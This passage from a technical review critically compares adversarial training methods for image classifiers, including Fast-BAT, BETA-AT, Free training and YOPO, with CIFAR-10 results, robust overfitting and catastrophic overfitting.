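which is one gradient step of size 1/λ, cut back to the budget. If we replace g by sign(g), we get the attack in Fast-AT. Each entry of sign(g) is 1 or −1 and keeps its value under a small enough change in θ, so the attack doesn't move and the implicit gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why Fast-AT has no response term. But a derivative of zero does not mean that the attack never responds to the model. When an entry of g changes sign, the attack on that pixel jumps, and the derivative doesn't register the jump.

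Fast-BAT keeps g without the sign, so the attack moves gradually. For each pixel i,

$$\frac{d\delta^*_i}{d\theta} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\dfrac{\partial g_i}{\partial\theta} & \text{if the pixel is strictly within its limits}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if it has reached a limit}\end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues obtain this from a more general formula by assuming that the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image are zero. The assumption is plausible because ReLU networks are piecewise linear. A version that kept the second derivatives scored 49.13% under PGD instead of 48.83%, and each pass through the data took about a third longer.

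The update then uses both terms:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha_1\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,\delta^*) - \alpha_2\Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta\ell(\theta,\delta^*)$$

Under the same assumption, the response term is the gradient of ‖g‖²/(2λ), where the norm includes only pixels within their limits. It works like a penalty on models whose loss changes steeply with the image.

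The response term is zero if the attacker exactly maximizes the defender's loss. Under Zhang and colleagues' own optimality conditions, the loss at an exact solution can have a nonzero slope only in directions where the attack has reached its limits. The implicit gradient has no component in those directions, so the product of the two is zero. This contradicts their argument, in an appendix, that the term generally remains nonzero even in this case because the attack has to stay within the budget. The term remains nonzero in Fast-BAT because the attacker solves the approximate problem with the penalty instead of maximizing the loss itself.

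Under the chain rule, α₁ and α₂ would be equal. Zhang and colleagues instead choose α₂ so that α₂/λ is a tenth of α₁. For ε = 8/255 they set λ to 255/5000, which makes α₂ about half a percent of α₁. Fast-BAT therefore makes only a small correction towards the total gradient. Their convergence proof uses the same step size for both terms, so it applies to a different update from the one used in the experiments.

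They trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. In the table, Fast-AT-GA is Fast-AT with a penalty that keeps the loss gradients at nearby inputs aligned. PGD-2 and PGD-7 are ordinary adversarial training with two and seven attack steps. The models in the fourth column were also trained at ε = 16/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 | Training time in minutes |
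|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.39% | 41.87% | 12.49% | 7.7 |
| PGD-2 | 81.97% | 41.73% | 15.40% | – |
| Fast-AT-GA | 79.71% | 43.24% | 17.97% | 25.1 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 18.79% | 20.5 |
| PGD-7 | 81.43% | 47.05% | 22.99% | 121.5 |

Fast-BAT gains 3.3 points over Fast-AT at the usual perturbation budget and takes almost three times as long to train. It also did better than Fast-AT under AutoAttack on the harder datasets CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The gain does not seem to come from gradients that mislead the attack. AutoAttack includes an attack that does not use gradients, and perturbations made on normally trained networks left the Fast-BAT model's accuracy at 78% or more, compared with about 49% under PGD on the model itself.

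PGD-7 omits the response term and still outperforms Fast-BAT by 1.9 points at the usual budget and by 4.2 points at the larger one. If a developer can train for six times as long, a better solution to the attacker's problem helps more than all of Fast-BAT's changes combined.

It is hard to tell how much the response term contributes to that package. Zhang and colleagues choose z by taking a preliminary gradient step, also without the sign, so Fast-BAT differs from Fast-AT in the number of steps, the missing sign, the step size and the response term. They do not report results for the same attack without the response term (α₂ = 0), which would settle the question. Their sensitivity test at ε = 16/255 uses four values of α₂, from 0.8% to 2.5% of α₁. Robust accuracy under PGD was 20.53% at the smallest value and peaked at 27.69% when α₂ was 1.25% of α₁, which could mean that the term helps.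 But three of the four results are identical to those from a separate test that changed λ and α₂ together, so the effect may come from the size of the attack step.

Robey and colleagues object that Fast-BAT is only "pseudo-bilevel". In a bilevel problem, the attacker's objective depends only on θ, but here it also depends on z, which they take to be the random starting point. They are right about the definition when z is random, but the objection matters little in practice. A developer could fix z, or average the defender's loss over the random choices of z, and either change would give a proper bilevel problem. A more serious problem is that the preliminary step makes z depend on θ too, and the formula for the implicit gradient omits that dependence.

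### LeGo-BiO

The defender in Fast-BAT needs to know the attacker's objective in order to differentiate it. Qiu and colleagues removed that requirement with LeGo-BiO, their method for a defender who sees only the perturbations that a black-box attacker returns. The defender still has to know how they respond to θ, and finds out by experiment:

1. Take the previous model and ask the attacker for a perturbation.
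2. Change one parameter θ_j by a small amount s, leave the others alone, and ask for a new perturbation.
3. Divide the difference between the two perturbations by the change in θ_j. The result estimates one column of dδ*/dθ.
4. Multiply this column by the slope of the defender's loss in δ, add the direct term for θ_j, and update θ_j.
5. Do the same for every other parameter.

Changing all parameters at once would take only one extra query, but it would reveal only how the attack responds to that combination of changes. The defender needs the separate effect of each parameter to update it, so a full round takes one query more than the number of parameters. In the toy game above, a defender at θ = 0.5 who asks for the attacks at 0.5 and 0.4 would get the same two numbers back, estimate the implicit gradient as 1, and recover the correct response term without seeing the attacker's objective.

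Qiu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18 and a budget of 10/255, slightly larger than usual. They attacked the model using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LeGo-BiO | 77.18% | 39.08% |
| Fast-BAT | 76.04% | 39.84% |
| Fast-AT-GA | 71.40% | 36.44% |
| Fast-AT | 73.34% | 32.56% |

These results show less about the response term than they seem to. The attacker and the defender both use cross-entropy in this experiment, so the game is zero-sum. If the attack were exact, the response term that LeGo-BiO estimates would be zero. The black box runs PGD, which is inexact, so the term may not vanish entirely. But if PGD takes signed steps, as it usually does, its output changes in jumps. A jump of 2/255 in one pixel, divided by a parameter change of 0.0001, gives an estimated slope of about 78,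 while most other small parameter changes would give zero.

The comparison also lacks ordinary adversarial training with the same PGD attacks held fixed. The other three methods all use faster, cruder attacks, so LeGo-BiO's lead over Fast-AT may come from the attack. LeGo-BiO also used a learning rate that rose and fell during training, while the others used a constant one, even though Zhang and colleagues list a varying rate among the tricks that Fast-AT relies on.

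The number of queries required is also hard to reconcile with the experiment. The network has 11,172,170 parameters, so one full round needs 11,172,171 queries, which would take about three hours at a thousandth of a second per query. Qiu and colleagues do not explain how they ran full rounds on this network. They recommend the method for problems with a moderate number of parameters, such as small adapter modules. For future work, they propose querying a random subset of parameters, which would need its own convergence analysis.

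Their convergence theorem also depends on the attacker. It assumes that every model has a single best attack, which changes smoothly with θ. If the attacks stay a fixed distance from the best one, the average squared gradient of the defender's objective falls only to a floor proportional to the number of parameters times the square of that distance. With 11 million parameters, this guarantee is weak unless the attacks are extremely accurate.

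### When several attacks are equally good

An attacker often has more than one best perturbation. In a zero-sum game, these tied perturbations can give the defender different gradients, but they all cause the same loss. With separate objectives, perturbations that the attacker values equally can also cause the defender different losses. The expression ℓ(θ, δ*(θ)) then has no definite value without a rule for how the attacker breaks ties.

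In the optimistic version of the problem, the attacker picks the tied attack that is best for the defender. In the pessimistic version, the attacker picks the worst. If S(θ) is the set of attacks that maximize the attacker's objective, the two problems are

$$\text{optimistic: } \min_\theta \min_{\delta\in S(\theta)} \ell(\theta,\delta) \qquad\qquad \text{pessimistic: } \min_\theta \max_{\delta\in S(\theta)} \ell(\theta,\delta)$$

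For example, let the attacker maximize θδ with δ between −1 and 1, and let the defender's loss be θ² + δ + 1. The attacker plays δ = −1 when θ is negative, for a loss of θ², and δ = 1 when θ is positive, for a loss of θ² + 2. At θ = 0 every δ is equally good for the attacker, and the loss can be anything from 0 to 2. An optimistic defender chooses θ = 0 and expects a loss of 0, but the loss could be 2. A pessimistic defender chooses a slightly negative value such as θ = −0.01, where the loss is certain to be 0.0001. The pessimistic problem has no exact minimum, since a negative value closer to zero is always slightly better. The implicit gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so the defender can't use it to detect the danger.

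Robey and colleagues' bilevel problem allows any attack that maximizes the margin and does not specify how to break ties. Their bound on the classification error holds regardless, because Proposition 1 covers every maximizer. But the cross-entropy that the defender minimizes can depend on which maximizer BETA returns.

A penalty on the size of the perturbation can remove ties. If the attacker in the example maximizes θδ − 0.05δ², the best response is δ = 10θ, cut off at −1 and 1. Each θ then has one best attack, and the jump at θ = 0 becomes a steep slope. The quadratic penalty in Fast-BAT has the same effect. Adding a penalty also changes the attacker's objective, so the defender trains against a well-defined solution to a slightly different problem.

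In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) allow the attacker to have several equally good responses and make the pessimistic assumption that it picks the one worst for the defender. The defender trains a spam filter, and the attacker chooses how often each of 1,000 common words appears in new spam. An earlier pessimistic model by Brückner and Scheffer used a quadratic penalty, which gave the attacker a unique best response and so removed the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic versions.

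Benfield and colleagues prove that ties occur in their model by showing that two different settings of the attacker's word generator can produce exactly the same email. These ties are harmless to the defender because the filter's loss depends only on the email. Other ties could matter, since one setting of the generator has to work for many emails at once, but the proof does not show that any exist.

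Benfield and colleagues' method leaves out the response term. It searches for a point that meets several conditions, including that the defender's loss is flat in θ with the attack held fixed. In the toy game with δ* = θ, that condition gives θ = 1 instead of the correct 1/2, and no point meets all the conditions. The theorem behind the method excludes such games because it assumes that the attacker's objective worsens at least in proportion to the distance from the best attacks. Near a smooth peak, the objective worsens only with the square of the distance. Benfield and colleagues do not show that their spam model satisfies this assumption, although their algorithm did converge in the runs they plot.

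They trained on the 2,000 oldest emails in a collection running from 1993 to 2007 and tested on later years. Their filter did no better than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001, and often worse, but it did better in later years, when spammers had changed their habits. It also beat Brückner and Scheffer's model every year from 2003, for at least one setting of how much spam the attacker could add. This result is weaker than it looks because a developer would have to choose the setting before seeing the future emails. The experiments do not show whether pessimism about ties helped, because they do not include an optimistic version of the same model.

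A follow-up, *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025), limits how far the attacker may change each message. Without a limit, the attacker would choose a string of random letters over a reworded scam, because the filter rates the random letters as less suspicious. Training against the limited attacker improved the filter, but the main comparison again uses the best settings for each test year.

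Ties occur in this model too, because many messages can get the same score from the filter. The attacker can adjust each message separately and always wants the lowest possible score, so all the best versions of a message have the same score and give the defender the same loss. The optimistic and pessimistic versions of the model are therefore the same problem. The tied messages still contain different features and can give the defender different gradients, as tied attacks do in a zero-sum game.

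## Did training with separate objectives produce more robust models?

BETA-AT holds the attack fixed while it updates the model, as the standard zero-sum method does, so only experiments can show whether it has an advantage. When Robey and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, their models were clearly more robust at the end of training than those from the standard methods. But models trained with the standard methods reach their best robustness earlier and then lose some of it. If we compare the best model from each method instead, the advantage almost disappears.

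### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, developers often train for as long as they can afford, because accuracy on new images rarely suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training behaves differently. They repeated the 2017 experiment on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate, the size of the steps in θ, after 100 passes through the data. Accuracy on attacked test images rose right after the cut and peaked at 56.8%. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images was still going down. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets:

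| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Lowering the learning rate gradually didn't help. It made the decline in robustness smoother but also lowered the peak. Larger networks were more robust overall but lost robustness in the same way.

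The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer sets aside some training images, attacks them regularly during training, and keeps the saved version of the model (checkpoint) that classifies them most accurately. With 1,000 images set aside, a smaller network reached 53.1% accuracy on attacked test images. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set, which makes the evaluation unfair, gave 53.3%.

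Early stopping also made the progress since 2017 look smaller. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, which looked like a big improvement on PGD training. But when Rice and colleagues took the best checkpoint of plain PGD training, with the same architecture and test attack, it scored 57.7%. The TRADES result had also come from an early checkpoint, and robust accuracy fell by 6.5 points when Rice and colleagues trained the model to the end. A fair test of a new method therefore has to compare its best checkpoint with the baseline's best checkpoint.

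### BETA-AT against the standard methods

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, at ε = 8/255. During training, PGD, TRADES and MART used ten attack steps, and BETA-AT used five, ten or twenty for each wrong class. The test attacks were FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA with 10 steps, and APGD, a version of PGD from AutoAttack. Each cell below gives the result for the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, followed by the result for the last one. The final column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks.

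| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | APGD (%) | Lowest of the five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.96 / 75.43 | 42.64 / 1.49 | 41.56 / 0.00 | 40.30 / 0.00 |
| PGD | 83.71 / 83.21 | 46.74 / 39.90 | 44.36 / 42.62 | 43.64 / 39.45 |
| TRADES | 81.64 / 81.42 | 47.85 / 42.31 | 43.34 / 41.33 | 43.34 / 40.97 |
| MART | 78.80 / 77.20 | 49.08 / 41.12 | 45.00 / 42.90 | 44.81 / 41.12 |
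| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02 / 86.67 | 44.02 / 43.22 | 41.44 / 41.02 | 41.44 / 41.02 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.67 / 45.39 | 44.32 / 44.12 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.96 / 48.67 | 45.27 / 45.25 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

Against a ten-step PGD attack, PGD training loses almost seven points of accuracy between its best and last checkpoints, while BETA-AT with ten steps loses 0.3. BETA-AT is impressively stable at all three step counts. The collapse of FGSM training is a separate failure, in which the model resists only the one-step attack it trained on.

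The best checkpoints are much closer. Under APGD, PGD training and ten-step BETA-AT differ by 0.04 points, or four of the 10,000 test images. BETA-AT leads by 0.7 points in the final column, but each figure has a standard error of about half a point, and the table doesn't include the spread between training runs. Ten-step BETA-AT's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher than PGD training's. Twenty-step BETA-AT has the highest robust accuracy in the table, half a point above MART, and much higher clean accuracy than MART.

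Some of the APGD results look odd. APGD is usually a stronger attack than PGD, yet the last checkpoint of PGD training scores 42.62% under APGD and only 39.90% under ten PGD steps. MART's last checkpoint shows the same pattern. The APGD runs may have stopped too early, or the table may contain an error. In either case, a model's robust accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy under any one attack, so the last checkpoint of PGD training has a robust accuracy of at most 39.45%, its score under 40 PGD steps. Using only the APGD results would greatly understate its overfitting.

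Robey and colleagues used AutoAttack to test other people's models but report no AutoAttack results for their own, which makes comparison with other work harder. In *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022) also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using ordinary adversarial training with ten PGD steps at ε = 8/255. Their best checkpoint scored 46.77% under AutoAttack. Twenty-step BETA-AT scored 45.27% under APGD, which should be the easier test. Training settings seem to matter at least as much here as the attacker's objective.

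### What nine attacks per image cost

BETA runs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10, so ten-step BETA-AT needs 90 attack steps, plus one pass to update the model. Ten-step PGD training needs only ten attack steps and the same update pass. Each BETA-AT update therefore takes about eight times as much computation as a PGD update, or about sixteen times as much if BETA uses twenty steps per class.

Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses far more resources than PGD or TRADES. They plot robustness against the time per pass through the data for 5, 10 and 20 steps, and describe the result as a trade-off between speed and performance. In the table, the lowest robust accuracy for the best checkpoint does rise with the number of steps, from 41.44% to 45.27%. But the five-step version already uses 45 attack steps per image, and its best checkpoint is less robust than the one from PGD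 training with ten steps.

The computation required also grows with the number of classes. CIFAR-100 would require 99 searches per image, and ImageNet would require 999, which is almost 10,000 attack steps at ten steps per search. Robey and colleagues tried BETA-AT only on CIFAR-10, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey's doctoral thesis, repeats that comparison.

Early stopping avoids the late decline with much less computation than BETA-AT. Attacking 1,000 held-out images after each pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images adds about 2% to the number of attacks. A developer who stops early loses very little robustness by using PGD training instead of ten-step BETA-AT.

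### Does the wrong attack objective cause robust overfitting?

Based on their results, Robey and colleagues suggest more broadly that robust overfitting is "an artifact of the use of improper surrogates", and that the right formulation is enough to remove it. They argue that a perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may not fool the model, so training on such perturbations need not make the model robust.

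I find this explanation hard to accept as it stands. It explains why a model might have weaknesses that the attack missed, but not why robustness would improve on training images while declining on test images, since the attacker maximizes the same cross-entropy on both.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because BETA-AT uses a different objective from PGD training and takes nine times as many attack steps on each image. A fairer control would restart the cross-entropy attack nine times and train on the most damaging result. Another useful test would use a problem with only two classes, where the two objectives have the same exact solution. If PGD training still overfitted there, the choice of objective could not be the reason.

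Dabouei and colleagues did nearly the opposite of BETA-AT. They left the attack alone and changed only how the defender updates the model. They had noticed that the gradients of individual images are larger and vary more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. After the learning rate drops, the gradients shrink in ordinary training but grow in adversarial training, so a few images can dominate an update. Their optimizer, ENGM, limits the length of each image's gradient before averaging.

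They measured overfitting as the fall from the best checkpoint to the last, as a percentage of the best. ENGM reduced it from 13.2% to 3.9% on CIFAR-10, from 20.9% to 7.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 26.4% to 10.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. It also raised the best checkpoint's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 46.77% to 49.24%, a clearer gain than BETA-AT's. (Another table entry puts ENGM's final accuracy so high that the fall would be only 0.5%, so one of the CIFAR-10 figures must be wrong. A faster approximation has consistent figures and a fall of about 5%.)

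On the same measure, ten-step BETA-AT falls only 0.6% under PGD, so it still suppresses overfitting more fully than ENGM. But ENGM can remove most of the overfitting while the attacker keeps maximizing cross-entropy. Full ENGM is also slow, as each update took about eight times as long, excluding the attack. The approximations needed only 25% to 40% more time.

Other remedies also leave the attacker's objective in place:

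- Weight perturbation trains the model to withstand small harmful changes to its own parameters as well as to the image. When Dabouei and colleagues added it to TRADES, overfitting fell from 5.9% to 4.6%. On RobustBench, a network trained this way scores 56.17%, compared with 53.42% for a larger network from Rice and colleagues.
- Smoothing makes the model's outputs or parameters change less sharply. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists learned smoothing among the current remedies, along with methods that treat the training examples responsible for overfitting differently.
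- Extra data was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping in the experiments of Rice and colleagues. They added 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled. The best checkpoint rose from 53.3% to 59.8%, and robust accuracy fluctuated late in training instead of steadily declining.

Rice and colleagues also tried three other methods that prevent ordinary overfitting, namely penalizing large weights, masking out part of each image, and blending pairs of images. Without early stopping, all three ended below the 53.1% that early stopping reached alone.

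The success of extra data suggests that the model memorizes details of its training images that do not carry over to new ones. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports evidence for this from test images that the model classified robustly at its peak but not at the end of training. The model still classified the unattacked versions correctly, so it had kept the useful features, but an attacker could now exploit the noise it had memorized. This fits the figures for PGD training, where clean accuracy drops by only half a point while robust accuracy drops by several.

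*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that overfitting is much milder at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255. Several explanations fit this result, so it does not settle which is correct. A larger budget leaves more room for a cross-entropy attack to find the wrong perturbation, but it also makes the training task harder and the gradients more variable. Dabouei and colleagues measured an average gradient length of 5.1 at 2/255 and 10.0 at 8/255.

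No independent group seems to have replicated BETA-AT's training results. Later papers on bilevel methods have used other comparisons. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) tests its solver on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against standard adversarial training, TRADES and two other bilevel solvers. In 2026, Qiu and colleagues went back to cross-entropy for both the attacker and the defender.

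The attacker's objective may contribute to robust overfitting, and changing both the objective and the search is one way to suppress this overfitting. However, the evidence that the objective is the main cause is weak.

### What the leading models use

If separate objectives were what adversarial training lacked, we would expect the most robust models to use them. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard does not list BETA-AT. Its top model, with 73.71% robust accuracy, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the usual min-max problem and uses ten-step PGD with the TRADES loss. The attacker cannot affect the clean-image term of that loss, so the game is still zero-sum if the attack maximizes the rest.

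Their improvement comes from scale. They trained about 230 combinations of network and dataset, fitted curves that predict loss from network size and the amount and quality of data, and used the curves to choose settings for larger runs. The top model trained on 500 million samples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. A network less than a third the size of the previous leader, trained with the same amount of compute, scored 71.59%, almost one percentage point higher.

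Wu, Song and colleagues report an even higher score in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025). Their best model, which is not on the leaderboard, reaches 74.97% under AutoAttack. They replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small patches. The training method is again ten-step TRADES, with 50 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, the same approach reached 44.07%, compared with 42.67% for RobustBench's top entry, which also used 50 million synthetic images.

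These results also count against the idea that the zero-sum objective makes overfitting unavoidable. Wu and colleagues tested the last checkpoint without stopping early, and longer training still helped. Between 2,000 and 6,000 epochs, their smaller transformer improved from 71.31% to 72.52%. The larger one improved from 72.17% to 74.97% between 2,000 and 10,000 epochs. They also smoothed the labels and averaged the parameters over time, which may have prevented some overfitting, but the data clearly mattered. In a shorter test under 40-step PGD, the smaller transformer scored 56.85% when it trained only on real images and 73.77% when 90% of its training images were synthetic.

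These scores aren't directly comparable to BETA-AT's 45%, because Robey and colleagues used a small network and no extra data. But RobustBench also lists an 18-layer network, similar in size to theirs, that was trained with 100 million synthetic images and scores 58.50%. The difference between that score and BETA-AT's is far larger than any between the best checkpoints of PGD training and BETA-AT.

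BETA-AT might still improve robustness when combined with more data. This would be worth testing, but it would take a lot of computation at the scale of the leading models. Bartoldson and colleagues needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their top model. With ten-step BETA in place of PGD, a single run would take roughly as much computation as their whole study, which used a little over 10²² operations for hundreds of runs. A developer with that much computing power could instead train for longer. The larger transformer gained 2.8 points from five times as much training, while ten-step BETA-AT gained at most 0.7 points over PGD for eight times the computation per update. The settings are too different for a precise comparison, but for now longer training on more data looks more promising.

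Part of the remaining error comes from the attacked images rather than from how the model is trained. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves that level off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the top model. The team judged that 727 of these no longer showed a recognizable example of the original class, and some clearly showed a different one. A model marked wrong on such an image may have classified it correctly.

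## Can attacks be made cheaply, reused or borrowed from another model?

BETA-AT increases the computation needed for each attack, but most developers want attacks that need less computation than PGD. They can shorten the search, start it from perturbations found earlier in training, take perturbations from another model, or build them into the training data. Training with short searches on the current model can come close to PGD training in robustness. Perturbations that never depend on the model being trained have so far given much weaker protection.

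### A single attack step

Training on plain FGSM attacks, which start from the clean image, usually fails. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that starting from a random point can make it work. Their method, Fast-AT, picks a random perturbation within the budget of 8/255, takes one signed gradient step of size 10/255, and clips the result back to the budget. Each update of θ needs two forward-and-backward passes, compared with eight for seven-step PGD. The attack still needs one new gradient from the current model for every batch.

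Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. All the runs below used the same faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic to speed up training.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
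| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Fast-AT trains almost six times as fast as PGD training with the same speedups, but it scores 4.6 points lower than the 50.69% that PGD training reached. Wong and colleagues describe Fast-AT as just as effective as PGD training, which holds if we compare it with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' network scored.

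It does achieve real robustness. Wong and colleagues used a verification program to compute the exact robustness of two small MNIST networks, without relying on any attack. At a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the Fast-AT network was provably robust on 96.8% of images and the PGD-trained network on 96.7%.

### Updating the attack and the model together

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, went further and removed the separate attack pass. A backward pass through a network can return the gradient with respect to the image as well as the gradient with respect to θ, at almost no extra cost. Free training uses both:

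$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta,\delta), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta \ell(\theta,\delta)\big)$$

The gradients for θ and δ are both computed before either is updated. The method trains on each batch m times in a row so that each image gets several attack steps, and it divides the number of passes through the data by m. Each new batch starts from the previous batch's perturbations, although those were computed for different images.

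The attack in Free training is therefore always one update behind the model. In the earlier game with loss θδ, fresh attacks kept θ between −0.1 and 0.1. With the same steps of 0.2, the Free rule makes θ swing between −0.3 and 0.3. Smaller steps shrink the swings in both cases, so a short delay does little harm if the model changes slowly.

Free training with m = 8 reached 46.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.84% for a network trained on seven-step PGD. It took 785 minutes, about as long as ordinary training, while the PGD-trained network took 5,418. Accuracy was lower with fewer replays, at 41.15% for m = 4 and 33.92% for m = 2.

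Much of this advantage disappears when PGD training also uses a modern learning-rate schedule. Wong and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy. Free training and seven-step PGD both took about 17.5 minutes, because Free training needed 80 passes through the data and PGD only 10. Fast-AT took 6.3 minutes.

YOPO, short for "You Only Propagate Once", saves time inside the attack. Its developers, a different group from the one behind Fast-BAT, are Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*. They describe the method as decoupling the attack from the training of the network, because the perturbation enters the network only through its first layer. If f₀ is that layer, the chain rule gives

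$$\nabla_\delta \ell = \Big(\frac{\partial f_0(x+\delta)}{\partial\delta}\Big)^{\!\top} p$$

where p is the slope of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing p requires a pass through the whole network, but the other factor needs only the first layer. YOPO-m-n works as follows:

1. Compute p with one full pass.
2. Hold p fixed and take n attack steps, using only the first layer.
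3. Repeat both steps m times, and add up the gradients with respect to θ at the m perturbations.
4. Update θ with the sum.

The attack is less independent of the network than "decoupling" suggests. All the later layers affect it through p, which YOPO recomputes m times for every weight update. The n steps that use only the first layer may also contribute less than they seem to. If that layer is a plain convolution, it is linear, so the gradient stays the same while p is fixed, and the n steps all point the same way and amount to one larger step.

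On a wide 34-layer network, YOPO-5-3 reached 47.98% accuracy under 20-step PGD after 476 minutes of training, compared with 47.04% after 2,713 minutes for ten-step PGD training. Using five full passes instead of eleven would only make training about twice as fast, so the rest of the speedup must come from shorter training and other differences. Free training does equally well on a similar network, where Shafahi and colleagues reached 48.03% with m = 10. This is unsurprising because Free training is almost the same as YOPO with n = 1.

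### Attack schedules and learned attackers

Early in training, even a crude attack finds perturbations that fool the network. Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, use this to save time. Their schedule begins with a few large attack steps and moves steadily towards many small ones:

$$K_t = K_{\min} + (K_{\max}-K_{\min})\,\frac{t}{T}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\tau}{K_t}$$

Here t is the current epoch, T the total number of epochs, K the number of attack steps, α the step size and τ a constant. A schedule rising from 2 to 10 steps would average about 6, so an update would take about 7 forward-backward passes instead of the 11 needed with 10 steps throughout. Ye and colleagues report similar or better robustness in a third to a half of the usual time. Every attack is still computed from scratch on the current θ.

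The convergence theorem is less helpful. It assumes that the loss curves downward in δ throughout the budget, so it has a single peak. As printed, it also guarantees only that the slope of the worst-case loss falls to a bound that grows with the distance between the attacked image and the original. That distance does not measure how good the attack is, so the theorem presumably needs the distance to the worst perturbation instead.

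A neural network can also learn to produce the attacks. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, train an attacker network to raise the loss while the classifier learns to lower it. They describe three versions:

- The naive attacker receives only the image. It has no direct information about θ and follows the classifier only through its own training, so it can fall behind.
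- The gradient attacker also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss on the clean image, which costs one more pass through the current model.
- The multi-step attacker applies the gradient attacker twice and recomputes the gradient in between.

Jiang and colleagues report better robustness than with PGD training, in less time, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, a classifier trained against any learned attacker may learn to defeat that particular attacker without becoming robust, and this would not be visible in the training loss.

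*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a network only to choose the settings for PGD. For each image, this "strategy network" picks the step size, the number of steps and the perturbation budget, and PGD then attacks the current classifier as usual. The strategy network is rewarded when the classifier's loss on the attack is high. It is also rewarded if, after one update on that attack, the classifier does well on clean images and resists a standard PGD attack. Because this second reward trains the strategy network to help the classifier, the game is not zero-sum. The second reward also requires an extra PGD attack on the updated classifier, which adds to the nested computation.

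### How one-step training collapses

Two of Wong and colleagues' one-step runs ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. It differs from the slow decline of robust overfitting, because robustness collapses within an epoch (one pass through the data) and on the training images too. It happens like this:

1. A one-step attack measures the slope of the loss at its starting point and jumps a long way in that direction. It works only if the slope there predicts the loss where the jump lands.
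2. The defender's loss counts only the landing point. Training can lower it by making the network robust, but also by bending the loss so that the slope is misleading.
3. Once the slope misleads, the perturbations do little damage. The network is then training on nearly harmless images, and its clean accuracy rises.
4. A multi-step attack measures the slope again along the way and finds the high loss that the jump missed.

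Suppose the loss is 0.2 on the clean image, 2.0 halfway to the perturbation limit and 0.1 at the limit. The loss initially rises away from the clean image, so FGSM jumps to the limit, where the loss is only 0.1. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak. Starting FGSM from a random point helps because its jumps land at many distances, so training also covers perturbations between the clean image and the limit.

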